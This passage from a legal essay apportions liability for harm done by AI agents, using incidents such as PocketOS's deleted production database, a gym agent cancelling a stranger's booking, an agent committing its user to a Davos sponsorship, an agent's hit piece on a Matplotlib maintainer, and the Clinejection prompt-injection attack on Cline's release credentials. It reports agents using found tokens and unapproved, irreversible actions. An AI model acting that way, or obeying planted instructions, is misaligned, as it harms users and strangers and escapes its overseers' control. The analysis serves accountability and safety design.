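Air crash investigations are a better example to follow. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board lets manufacturers contribute their expertise but writes the conclusions itself. Federal law keeps the board's reports on probable cause out of damages suits, but claimants can generally use the facts its investigators collected. A similar body for AI agents could take custody of the model, the scaffold and the logs soon after an incident, and let every potential defendant propose tests. Until one exists, that work falls to the courts, which can order companies to hand over evidence and can appoint their own experts. The developer also has to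 keep the model until it can be tested. If Anthropic had deleted the version of Mythos 5 that published the package, nobody could repeat the resampling tests, and Irregular would have to argue its case from a transcript in which the model repeatedly wrote that nothing was real.

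## The PocketOS deletion: when the victim is also the user

Hugging Face and the companies that Claude broke into had no part in running the agents that harmed them. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses, was using the agent that deleted its database in April 2026. Because it was both user and victim, a jury would add its carelessness as a user to its carelessness as a victim. PocketOS also had contracts with two of the companies it might sue, and those contracts probably matter more than any percentages of fault a jury could assign.

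### Nine seconds on a Friday

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on April 25, the day after the deletion. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor as the scaffold and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers test changes. When it found a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It found an access token, which works like a password for software, in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers relied on. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the database.

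The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) relied on Crane's post and brought the story to a wider audience.

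Railway had recovered the data by April 27. Its account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer got everything back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) also describes the recovery as apparently complete, and notes that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented on its role. PocketOS's lasting loss was therefore probably a few days of disruption and a lot of staff time.

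Railway confirms that an agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the agent's request deleted a production volume. Other details come only from Crane, including the staging task, the safety rules PocketOS says it had written for the agent, the token's original purpose (managing web domains) and the harm to the rental companies. Abdelwahab repeats that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but Railway had no obvious way to know that independently.

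Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its rules. This is weak evidence, because the model wrote it afterwards, in reply to an accusing question, and may have produced a plausible reason rather than the real one. Anthropic had to withdraw its first conclusions about the Irregular incidents because it had trusted what its models wrote about their beliefs. Also, the rule that the agent quoted against itself was about destructive "git commands", which manage versions of code, and a deletion request to Railway isn't one. Cursor's activity log would be much more useful to a jury, since it should show what the agent had read and whether anyone approved the command.

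### What each party could have done

The missing precautions below are inferences from the two companies' accounts.

| Party | What went wrong | Missing precaution | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model developer | The model deleted something nobody had asked it to delete | Train the model to ask before an irreversible step | Crane and the agent's explanation |
| Cursor, scaffold maker | The deletion command ran without effective approval | Hold such commands until a person approves them | Crane; PocketOS's settings are not public |
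| PocketOS, as user | The agent could read a powerful token | Keep tokens out of files the agent can open | Crane and Railway agree |
| PocketOS, as victim | Its latest usable backup was three months old | Copy the database regularly to another company's servers | Crane |
| Railway, host | The token covered the whole account, and deletion was immediate | Make narrow tokens the default and delay every deletion | Railway concedes both points |

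Railway probably had the easiest precaution to take, because it only had to extend a safeguard it had already built. When a person deleted a volume through its website, Railway kept the data for 48 hours, but when software sent the deletion request directly, the deletion took effect immediately.

Railway probably also had a warning. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer deleted the wrong volume by the same route and lost a production database. The customer's request for help, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), does not mention an agent. In a second thread on Railway's support forum, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. The documentation helps Railway's defense, although the April 13 loss suggests that customers could easily miss the difference.

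Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's powers could have been limited. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit one to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. It is unclear whether a narrower token would have helped. The kinds of stored token that Abdelwahab lists differ in where they work, and he mentions no limit on what they can do there. A company's web domains usually point to its production system, so a token restricted to production might still have let the agent delete the database. In that case, choosing the broad token was not a but-for cause of the loss, though leaving it where the agent could read it was.

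The old backup raises a similar question. Railway's *Backups* describes daily, weekly and monthly copies, but Crane says these vanished along with the volume, so PocketOS needed a recent copy stored elsewhere. Since Railway eventually recovered the data, such a copy would only have spared PocketOS the days before the recovery, though those days account for most of what it lost.

### When one company holds two shares

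In the wholesaler example, the bookkeeper bore 30% of the fault and the wholesaler 20%. If the wholesaler had run the agent itself, its share would have been 50%, and under a 50% bar it would have lost its whole claim even though nobody had behaved any worse.

PocketOS could easily end up near the same threshold. Texas law, which Cursor's terms select, bars recovery by a claimant who is more than 50% responsible, while California has no such bar. This example assumes that the disruption cost PocketOS $200,000 (Crane gives no figure) and that a court reached the question of fault. The percentages below are invented.

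| PocketOS | Railway | Cursor | Anthropic | PocketOS is entitled to, in Texas | PocketOS is entitled to, in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 30% | 12% | 10% | $104,000 | $104,000 |
| 55% | 25% | 10% | 10% | $0 | $90,000 |

Adding seven percentage points to PocketOS's share of fault reduces its recovery by $104,000 in Texas and $14,000 in California. The first row seems slightly more plausible, because Railway's immediate deletion turned a recoverable mistake into an emergency. But keeping no recent backup elsewhere was an obvious lapse that would have been cheap to avoid, and a victim should expect reduced damages for that. In Texas, all three defendants would also share an interest in stressing it.

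### A loss that is only money

A jury might never assign these percentages. The first obstacle is the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence suits over purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant's person or property.

In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship lost two weeks' use of it. The US Supreme Court denied the charterer's claim because the propeller wasn't its property. Courts worry that financial losses have no natural limit. For example, deleting a car-rental company's database disrupts the company, then the traveler who had booked a car, then whoever was waiting for the traveler. Courts also think businesses can deal with many of these losses in advance, through contracts or insurance.

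PocketOS's position is close to that of the contractor in *LAN/STV v. Martin K. Eby Construction* (2014). The contractor was building a light-rail line in Dallas and lost money because of errors in an architect's plans. It had a contract with the transit authority but none with the architect. A jury put the damages at $5 million and assigned 45% of the responsibility to the architect, 40% to the authority and 15% to the contractor. The Supreme Court of Texas threw out the award because the contractor could have protected itself in its contract with the authority. PocketOS apparently got Anthropic's model through Cursor, so Anthropic could argue that PocketOS should have bargained with Cursor for protection.

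California is somewhat more willing to allow negligence claims by people who have no contract with the defendant. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the state's highest court let a restaurant sue its landlord's contractor over a slow renovation because the work was clearly meant to affect the restaurant. But in 2022 the court refused to apply that exception to a borrower whose dispute with a bank arose from their contract. A negligence claim by PocketOS against Railway would probably fail for the same reason.

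PocketOS could reply that the agent damaged its property by deleting its data. American courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance cases, about whether losing data counts as property damage. A federal court in Arizona held in 2000 that the loss of a computer's stored programming was physical damage, while a federal appeals court held in 2003 that data isn't tangible property. The recovery also weakens PocketOS's argument, because Railway can say the data was only unavailable for a few days.

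### What the contracts leave

Even if a claim succeeded, the defendants' terms of service would limit what the victim could recover. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in force since June 2025 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, limit its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They exclude liability for lost data and revenue, even when Anthropic was negligent, and leave the customer to judge when a person should review the model's output. Anthropic promises to indemnify customers against claims that they infringed someone's intellectual property, but not against claims over a destructive act.

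If PocketOS had no account of its own with Anthropic, it never accepted those terms. They might then matter mainly to Cursor, if it had bought the model on standard terms and wanted contribution from Anthropic. A cap equal to a year's fees is tiny for most customers, but Cursor may pay Anthropic so much that the cap would hardly limit its claim. The exclusion of certain losses could still limit it.

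Cursor's *Terms of Service* limit its liability to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. They exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, and make users bear the risk of relying on Cursor's suggestions. Under a separate clause, anyone who turns on the feature that runs code without asking for confirmation accepts all the resulting risks, including data loss, and becomes "solely responsible" for safeguards. Whether PocketOS had turned it on is not public. If it had, the clause closely fits the deletion. If the feature was off and the command still ran without confirmation, Cursor would lose its best defense and have to explain why its product failed.

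The version of the terms also matters. Cursor's posted terms send disputes to the courts of two Texas counties, but ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* describes mandatory arbitration, with 30 days to opt out. PocketOS may have accepted either version or negotiated its own agreement.

Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), last updated in January, makes customers responsible for their own backups and tells them not to keep their data only on Railway. It excludes liability for the loss or recovery of data and caps other liability at 12 months' payments. PocketOS may have been on the standard plan instead. Railway's *Terms of Service* includes a summary of that plan's terms, which also lists liability caps, an indemnity from the customer, and arbitration.

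| Standard contract | Cap on the company's liability | Losses excluded | Claims the customer must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial | 12 months' fees | Lost data, revenue and profits | Third-party claims over its inputs or prohibited uses |
| Cursor | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Claims arising from misuse, breach of the terms or infringing inputs |
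| Railway, enterprise | 12 months' fees | Loss or recovery of data, lost business | Third-party claims arising from its negligence or unauthorized use |

Suppose PocketOS paid Cursor $200 a month and Railway $500 a month. In the first row of the fault table, Cursor's share of the loss is $24,000 and Railway's is $60,000. The caps reduce these shares to $1,200 and $6,000. Railway also excludes data loss, so it might owe nothing. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, so Cursor could presumably pay a large judgment, but that wouldn't raise the cap.

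PocketOS has a few ways around these terms. Railway's enterprise agreement doesn't limit damages for gross negligence, which in California means a lack of even slight care or an extreme departure from what a reasonable company would do. The April 13 loss would be PocketOS's best evidence. But Railway had documented the danger, and eleven days is a short time to change how a service handles deletions, so a court seems more likely to find ordinary negligence. PocketOS could sue Cursor under Texas's consumer protection statute, which restricts waivers and also protects businesses with assets below $25 million. It would have to show that Cursor misled it. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems, but Cursor might argue that "can" doesn't guarantee they will.

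The terms also split the dispute between forums. A claim against Cursor might go to a Texas court, and one against Railway to a San Francisco court or an arbitrator. A Texas jury could assign some of the fault to Railway even though it was not a party, while an arbitrator in the Railway case blamed Cursor. Each finding could reduce what PocketOS collects. After the data was recovered, Crane wrote warmly about working with Railway to improve its tools, and PocketOS is not known to have sued anyone.

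### The car-rental companies

PocketOS's customers didn't choose the agent, store the token or decide where to keep the backups, so a jury would probably assign them no fault. They also didn't accept the upstream companies' terms just by subscribing to PocketOS, and a contract generally can't cap damages for someone who never agreed to it.

The economic loss rule is a bigger problem for them. A rental company that lost a Saturday's bookings looks a lot like the charterer in *Robins*, because Railway damaged at most someone else's database. The company could argue that the booking records belonged to it and that PocketOS only stored them. It could also rely on *J'Aire*, but Railway hosts all kinds of businesses and did not design its service specifically for PocketOS's customers. The rental company's most realistic claim is against PocketOS under their contract, which may contain another cap.

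If a court did allow a claim against Railway, PocketOS might still end up paying. The enterprise agreement requires the customer to indemnify Railway for outsiders' claims that result from the customer's negligence, and the liability cap doesn't apply to indemnities. If a rental company recovered $10,000 from Railway, PocketOS could therefore owe Railway the full $10,000, while its claim for its own $200,000 loss would stay capped at a year's fees. Railway might have to bear part of the $10,000 itself, because California courts are reluctant to read a general indemnity clause as covering a company's own active negligence. Even so, an indemnity clause in a small customer's contract may be the upstream companies' best protection against outsiders' claims.

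### Who has a reason to fix what

If contractual caps on liability leave almost the whole loss with a company that is both user and victim, that company has a strong reason to be careful. In the earlier four-party model, it would take both of its precautions, while the model developer and the scaffold maker would take none. The chance of an accident would fall to 6%, and the total cost would be $76,000, against $52,000 under an accurate negligence rule without caps. The outcome would be no worse than under a rule that assigns each role a fixed quarter of the loss. Under that rule, the combined company would bear half the loss and still take both precautions, while the developer and the scaffold maker would still have too little at stake to take any.

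A respectable argument for caps is that Railway can't tell whether a customer's database holds a hobby project or a rental business's bookings, so it can't easily charge each customer for the risk. The customer knows what its data is worth and can buy backups to match. Weil and Arnold's case for letting companies allocate liability by contract fits this part of the problem well.

The argument is weaker for dangers that customers don't know about, and Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. Railway's safeguard would also have cost little per customer. If a deletion delay cost $100,000 to build and protected 10,000 customers, each would have paid $10. But few customers could have negotiated for it, because they accept the enterprise agreement just by using the service.

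Companies usually reply that customers punish failures even when courts don't. That was partly true here. Within days of Crane's post, Railway had recovered the data and changed its system so that deletions requested by software can also be undone for 48 hours. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to clarify what each token can do. A year's fees from one customer could hardly have forced those changes, but the risk of losing many customers might have.

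The customer who lost a database to the same hazard on April 13 had much less influence. That customer had only a support thread, where an employee pointed to the documentation. Railway may already have been planning a change, but the route was still open when PocketOS's agent used it. Publicity seems to have made the difference, and most victims can't count on getting it.

Publicity also tends to produce narrow repairs. The new delay on deleting volumes didn't apply when another customer later erased a production database with a command inside the database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer, docrocket-mad, cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help, but a reply said that Railway could do nothing without backups. In sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, users welcomed the two-day delay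 but still wanted keys with narrower powers. In September, Railway added commands for scheduling backups and for restoring a database to an earlier moment without overwriting the original (*Changelog #0306*, 2026). These would help with a wider range of mistakes, though Railway does not link them to PocketOS.

Anthropic and Cursor faced less pressure, perhaps because Crane aimed most of his anger at Railway and said he would write about the model's responsibility later. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the same underlying mistake recurred in July, when the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups saved only part of the data. One such report is little evidence of how often the model does this, but it suggests that users shouldn't rely on reputation alone to make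 models safer. The contracts give them little else to rely on unless legislators void such clauses, as some bills would.

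## A sold-out fitness class: how much fault an ordinary user carries

PocketOS bore much of the loss its own agent caused. When an Australian man asked an agent to get him into a popular gym class, the person harmed was a stranger who had been first on the waitlist. The stranger lost very little, but the same thing could happen on a waitlist for an operation. A court would then have to decide how much care people owe to others when they give an agent a short request and leave it to work.

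### What the user asked for

ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported the incident on August 10, 2026, and called the man Andrew. Men's Fitness names him as Andrew Bird, head of AI at the technology company Affinda, so he isn't a typical user. His scaffold was OpenClaw, free software that runs on the user's device and takes requests through messaging apps. Bird wrote in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, a post on Affinda's website, that the model was Claude Opus 4.6.

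Bird first asked the agent to book him into a class that filled up quickly. The agent discovered that the booking software would let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. Bird was also fourth on a waitlist, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that, as a test, it had canceled the reservation of the person in first place, which had moved Bird up to third. Bird told the agent to undo the cancellation. It couldn't, because the software let anyone cancel anyone's reservation but stopped users from making bookings for other people or adding them to a waitlist. The person who had been first would have to rejoin at the back.

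Reports disagree about the order of events. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* says the agent removed the stranger before Bird asked about the waitlist. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and Information Age put the removal afterwards. If the removal came first, Bird's question can't have caused it, and any fault on his part must lie in how he set the agent up and watched it.

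The evidence is thin in other ways too. Bird writes that the bot could cancel other members' reservations but doesn't say that it did. The account of an actual cancellation rests on messages between him and the agent. The booking software company told ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters, and Information Age found that many readers doubted the story because Bird's employer sells AI products.

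### What due care requires of a user

A court would compare Bird with a reasonable person in his position. American courts, at least, take a person's special knowledge into account, so they would expect more of the head of AI at a software company than of someone who installed OpenClaw on a friend's advice.

Choosing the wrong tool can be careless, like hiring a plainly incompetent builder. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes a program that breaks a goal into steps and alerts the user only if it needs passwords or payment details. Removing a stranger from a waitlist requires neither, so it would not trigger an alert. In February, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said of the tool and its security, "It's simply not done yet" (The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026)). A professional should probably have known this, but an ordinary user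 could reasonably assume that such a popular program was safe. Steinberger also told Information Age that any scaffold could have done the same. If so, choosing OpenClaw was not a but-for cause of the harm.

Bird had to let the agent make bookings in his name, but he could have required it to get his approval for anything else. That would have stopped the removal, provided the scaffold enforced it, and the agent could still have booked a place while he was asleep, which is much of the reason for using one. A simple restriction on his account might not have helped, because the booking software accepted cancellations from people who had no right to make them.

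The day after ABC's report, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency similarly advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid granting them broad access, and review what they do, particularly where other people may be affected (ASD, 2026). The notice came too late to set the standard for Bird, but people who use agents now will find it harder to claim they weren't warned.

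To be at fault, a user has to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the exact flaw that an agent will find. The Next Web quotes the security researcher Florian Roth, who argued that Bird had asked to move to first place when no legitimate feature allowed it. Engadget disagreed, pointing out that AI companies constantly use bookings to advertise their agents, so a customer shouldn't have to add "without hacking". Engadget seems right about the request to book a class. Roth's point is stronger for the waitlist, because nobody can move up a queue without someone else losing a place. Even so, Bird asked whether moving up was possible, and he might reasonably have expected an answer before the agent acted.

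A better prompt might have prevented the removal. Graham Barlow of TechRadar now tells agents to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. Because this takes only one sentence, leaving it out may soon look careless. But a victim would have to show that the instruction would probably have prevented the harm, and in Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 run, a similar reminder lost much of its effect after a few more turns.

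Due care includes what a user does after the harm occurs. Bird had the agent write to the software provider about the flaw, and he approved the email, but nobody appears to have contacted the person who lost the place. Bird could also have asked the gym to restore that person's place, which would have taken him almost no effort.

### A sponsorship and an attack on a volunteer

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses two other incidents in which an agent went further than its user expected. The *New York Times* reported in March that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The organizers threatened to bar him from the event, and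 he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

Heyneman bore most of the cost, and a court would probably start with contract law. American statutes on electronic transactions let software form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms, but Heyneman could argue that he never gave the agent authority to buy a sponsorship. A spending limit wouldn't necessarily have protected him, because the agent made a promise without needing to make a payment. He would have had to tell it not to agree to anything on his behalf, which is a fairly obvious precaution for someone who lets software negotiate with strangers overnight.

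Scott Shambaugh had no connection with the agent that attacked him. He is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python tool for drawing charts. In February, an account apparently run by an OpenClaw agent offered a small improvement to the code, and Shambaugh closed the request (Willison, 2026). The agent then published an article accusing him of discrimination and hypocrisy, but later backtracked and apologized (Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*).

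According to Yao, the agent's operator reportedly gave it few instructions and broad freedom to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and write a blog, and did not read the article before it appeared. Gizmodo thought the evidence pointed to a careless person who had directed the agent to write exaggerated posts. Either way, the operator looks more careless than Bird. Anyone who lets an agent respond to criticism and publish without supervision should expect it to eventually write something unfair about a real person.

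Shambaugh might still lose a defamation case. In the United States, a private person generally has to prove a false statement of fact and at least negligence in publishing it. A court could treat "hypocrisy" as an opinion.

### Finding the point where the agent left the task

Yao proposes that courts divide responsibility in such cases by examining the interaction log, the timestamped record of what the user wrote and what the agent did. A court would find the step that caused the harm and ask how that step related to the task the user had authorized.

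The method draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together. They intend to do something jointly, fit their plans around each other's, respond to each other and stay committed, and they all know this about one another. AI agents behave enough like partners that users supervise them less, though Yao does not claim that AI models meet Bratman's conditions. Harm can follow when the agent's plan departs from what the user wanted.

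| Type of interaction | Who plans | Closest existing law | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The user controls each step | Product defects and failure to warn | The ordinary rules apply |
| Joint planning, agent carries out the task | The user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer may be liable for means the user didn't approve |
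| Joint planning, user follows the agent's advice | The agent recommends and the user acts | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | Depends on whether the user could judge how reliable the advice was |
| Autonomous drift | The agent substitutes its own goal | An employee's departure from the job | The developer is strictly liable and the user is not liable |

An employer who controls how a job is done is liable for an employee's carelessness, but a client who only specifies the result generally isn't liable for an independent contractor's careless methods. Yao treats a user who tells an agent to "arrange a speaking slot" like the client. The injured person could normally sue the contractor, but nobody can sue an agent, so the framework assigns fault to whoever built or deployed the agent without suitable limits. Heyneman would share the fault only if he had knowingly given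 the agent general authority to make contracts or payments.

When a professional follows an agent's advice, their share of the fault under the framework depends on whether they had a fair chance to question it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. If the product had presented the cases as genuine, without sources or any sign of uncertainty, its developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If the product had displayed an instruction to check a legal database and the lawyers hadn't done so, they would bear most of the fault.

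Employers are liable for harm an employee causes during a minor detour from the job, but not during a "frolic", in which the employee abandons the job for purposes of their own. Yao's example of an agent on a frolic is a companion chatbot that gradually starts encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm, although the user never asked for this. The user bears no responsibility, and the developer is liable for a defective design because nothing made the system check that it was still following the user's wishes.

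To classify a harmful step, Yao asks four questions:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or actions connect that goal to the step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had received?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary, for example by being irreversible or affecting someone else, without confirmation?

If the goal and the chain exist but the agent lacked permission, the contractor rule applies. If the agent pursued a new aim that the user never saw, the step is drift. The answer to the last question shows whether the agent should have asked first, but doesn't affect the category.

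One incident can involve several categories. In the Shambaugh case, the operator's original instructions fall under joint planning. The agent's decision to write a personal attack was closer to drift, since neither the instructions nor any checked facts supported it. The agent then published the attack without approval, which raises a question about the scaffold's design.

### Applying the method to the fitness class

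Bird set the goal of getting into a full class. Booking months ahead served that goal directly, although the gym's rules didn't allow it. Canceling the stranger's reservation also moved him closer to a place in the class. The software allowed the agent to change other people's bookings, but Bird had not given it permission to. The cancellation affected a third party and the agent couldn't reverse it, so the agent should have asked him first. This looks like joint planning by unauthorized means, and Bird would not automatically answer for it.

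But the agent described the cancellation as a test. If it was exploring the booking system for its own sake, a court might call that drift, and Bird would owe nothing. Bird's liability could therefore depend on a few words in the log about why the agent acted. Those words may be unreliable, as Mythos 5's written reasoning turned out to be. A court would be safer relying on the sequence of actions and treating the stated purpose as weak evidence.

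The contractor rule also assumes that someone other than the user deployed the agent. Bird ran OpenClaw himself, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* lists him as the alleged deployer. Moving liability from the user to the deployer would therefore leave it with him. Because OpenClaw is free software that people run on their own machines, a court would have to separate the choices Bird made when he set up the agent from those that came with the software.

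### Vague prompts, missing logs and chains of agents

The less a client controls a contractor's methods, the stronger the client's defense. The same rule could reward users of agents for being vague. A user who writes "get me into that class" would be better protected than one who explains how to do it, even though the vague prompt leaves more room for harm. Yao partly addresses this by increasing the user's share of fault when the user knowingly grants wide autonomy or ignores warning signs. That would be easier to apply to Shambaugh's attacker than to an ordinary user who didn't realize how much freedom a short prompt gave the agent. Contractor law already contains another possible answer, since a client can be liable for choosing a contractor carelessly or giving careless instructions.

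The log may also be missing, or the party with the most to lose may hold it. Yao would let courts assume that missing records would have hurt the party responsible for keeping them (an adverse inference), or make that party disprove the claim. The framework also treats inadequate logging as evidence of defective design. These rules should work well against a large developer but could be harsh on someone like Bird, whose scaffold ran on his own device. If an ordinary user wiped an old laptop before hearing of any complaint, a court should be slow to draw an adverse inference, and should ask why the scaffold maker hadn't made secure logging the default.

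The booking company's servers probably recorded when the cancellation arrived, and Bird's messages are timestamped, including one from 8:48 p.m. in which the agent explained why it couldn't restore the stranger's place. Comparing the two would show whether Bird asked about the waitlist before or after the removal, without relying on his memory or the agent's account.

Fault is harder to divide when one agent instructs another. Suppose Bird's agent had asked another company's agent to get him to the top of the list, and that agent had canceled the reservation. The second agent would have done roughly what it was told, and Bird's agent would not have canceled anything itself. A court could ask Yao's four questions at each handover, but different companies might hold different parts of the record, which Yao accepts will be more complicated. The framework also doesn't settle which agent should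 have asked Bird for approval. Joint and several liability would at least spare the victim from waiting while the companies argued over who was at fault.

### What a reasonable agent should do

Yao turns the framework into four duties for developers, together called the Reasonable Agent Standard:

- **Confirmation.** The agent must describe any high-risk action and get approval before taking it.
- **Transparency.** When someone may rely on its advice for an important decision, it must disclose its sources and how uncertain it is.
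- **Checks during the run.** It must check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, especially in long or sensitive tasks.
- **Logging.** Whoever controls the records must keep a tamper-evident log of prompts, actions, permissions and approvals.

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can already require approval before they run commands or use the network. But an agent can also harm someone through an action that looks technically harmless, such as sending an ordinary cancellation request for somebody else's booking. Yao wants approval steps to cover such legal and financial risks too. A single permission screen at setup gives little protection when an agent keeps running for weeks.

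A user who switches to an autonomous mode after a clear and specific warning would bear more of the fault. But Yao would limit what that choice excuses, so permission to send replies would not cover inventing damaging claims about a stranger. This limit seems sensible because the stranger never agreed to the risk.

An advantage of the duties is that a jury can more easily see whether a product has an approval step than judge a model's training. Their effect is less certain. Yao acknowledges that users may start approving everything out of habit, that uncertainty notices may overload them, and that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions or how people actually rely on agents.

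### Making the user answer for everything

Yao describes a common view that the person who gave the instruction should bear full responsibility, because the agent merely carries out that person's will. Australian organizations may already be close to this position. The law firm Mallesons expects them to be liable in many cases for what their agents do, including in negligence, but its analysis concerns organizations rather than individuals booking gym classes.

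Making users fully liable would be simple, and a victim would know whom to sue. It would also make users consider the possible harm to strangers each time they started a run, and give them more reason to pay for agents that behave well.

If the user bore the whole loss, the other people who could take most of the useful precautions would have no reason to take them. A user without money might not take care either. Users could put pressure on developers by switching to safer products, but they rarely know which products are safer, and terms like Cursor's would make it hard for them to recover the money afterwards.

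### Following the ability to prevent harm

Another approach assigns liability according to who could have prevented the harm. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the user's goal triggered the incident, the agent's autonomy accelerated it, and the booking system's broken authorization was the vulnerability. He thought safeguards should cover all three.

The booking company could probably have prevented the harm most cheaply, because it already checked who was making a booking and only had to run a similar check on cancellations. People could have exploited the flaw too, so the company needed that check whether or not anyone used agents. The company would be a defendant here, since its weak security harmed someone else.

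OpenClaw's makers could have added an approval step that protected people on every website, including sites with undiscovered flaws. Information Age quotes Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology, as saying that OpenClaw gives a model tools and planning without strong guardrails. Bird could also have prevented the removal, but he could control only his own agent, and he would have had to keep watching it.

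This approach gives each party a reason to take the precautions it can easily take. But if courts look only at the control a company actually had, a scaffold maker might avoid building approval steps or monitoring so that it could say it had no way to intervene. Courts should therefore ask what the company could reasonably have built.

Suppose an agent removed a patient from a waitlist for an operation, and the patient had to pay $20,000 to have it done privately. In the table below, the user's share depends on what the user knew and whether the request came before the removal. The booking company bears half of the rest because its precaution was so cheap, and the remaining defendants split the other half. All the percentages are invented.

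| Situation | User | Booking company | Scaffold maker | Model developer | User owes under several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user, removal before any question about the queue | 12% | 44% | 22% | 22% | $2,400 |
| AI professional, removal before the question | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% | $4,000 |
| AI professional, removal after asking to reach the top | 40% | 30% | 15% | 15% | $8,000 |

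An ordinary user who asked only for an appointment, and had no warning that the agent might interfere with other people's bookings, could fairly argue for no share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the user assigned 12% could have to pay the full $20,000 and then recover the rest from three companies. Several liability would protect that user, but the patient would lose another $4,400 if nobody behind the free scaffold could pay.

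## When an outsider hijacks the agent

When an outsider hijacks an agent, the worst wrongdoer acts deliberately and usually can't be found. In the gym incident, by contrast, nobody meant to make a stranger lose a place in the class. An agent receives its user's instructions as text, just as it receives the emails, files and web pages it reads. An outsider can therefore plant instructions in something the agent will read, and if the agent follows them, the outsider can use its permissions. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

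American courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades, mostly in suits against landlords and shops whose poor security let a criminal in.

### The altered Cline release

Cline makes a coding tool that programmers install on their computers. On December 21, 2025, it set up an agent to answer problem reports posted on its page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anthropic supplied the model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the software that ran it as an agent. Cline wrote the prompt and chose the permissions, which allowed anyone with a GitHub account to trigger the agent and allowed the agent to run commands.

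The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could use a planted instruction to get from this agent to the credentials Cline used to publish new versions. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), he says he reported the flaw on January 1 and tried three more times to reach the company before publishing his findings on February 9. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But Cline admits in its *Postmortem* (2026) that it deleted the wrong credential for npm, the registry that distributes one version of the tool. The next day, someone emailed Khan anonymously, saying they had working credentials. Khan warned Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all.

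On February 17, someone used the surviving credential to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, the agent software from the gym incident. Cline replaced it about eight hours later. By then, programmers had downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to The Hacker News (2026). A researcher quoted in that article considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the altered version didn't start it. Cline found no evidence that the attacker had exposed users' data (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1680*, 2026). *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, disputes Cline's low severity rating. The objection seems fair, since the harm was small only because the attacker chose a harmless program.

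The attacker probably got in through the agent. Khan calls the agent the most obvious route but says the evidence is unclear, while the independent investigation concludes that the attacker used it. If the attacker obtained the credential another way, the model's behavior was not a but-for cause of the harm, so Anthropic would owe nothing. Cline's failure to delete the right credential was a but-for cause either way.

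The investigation also found that the attacker had copied Khan's test, which was publicly visible before he announced the flaw. Cline might argue that Khan was partly at fault for that. But Khan had tested a copy of Cline's code, not the original, and the first signs of an intrusion appeared on January 31, a month after Cline received his report.

### Whether the attacker gets a percentage

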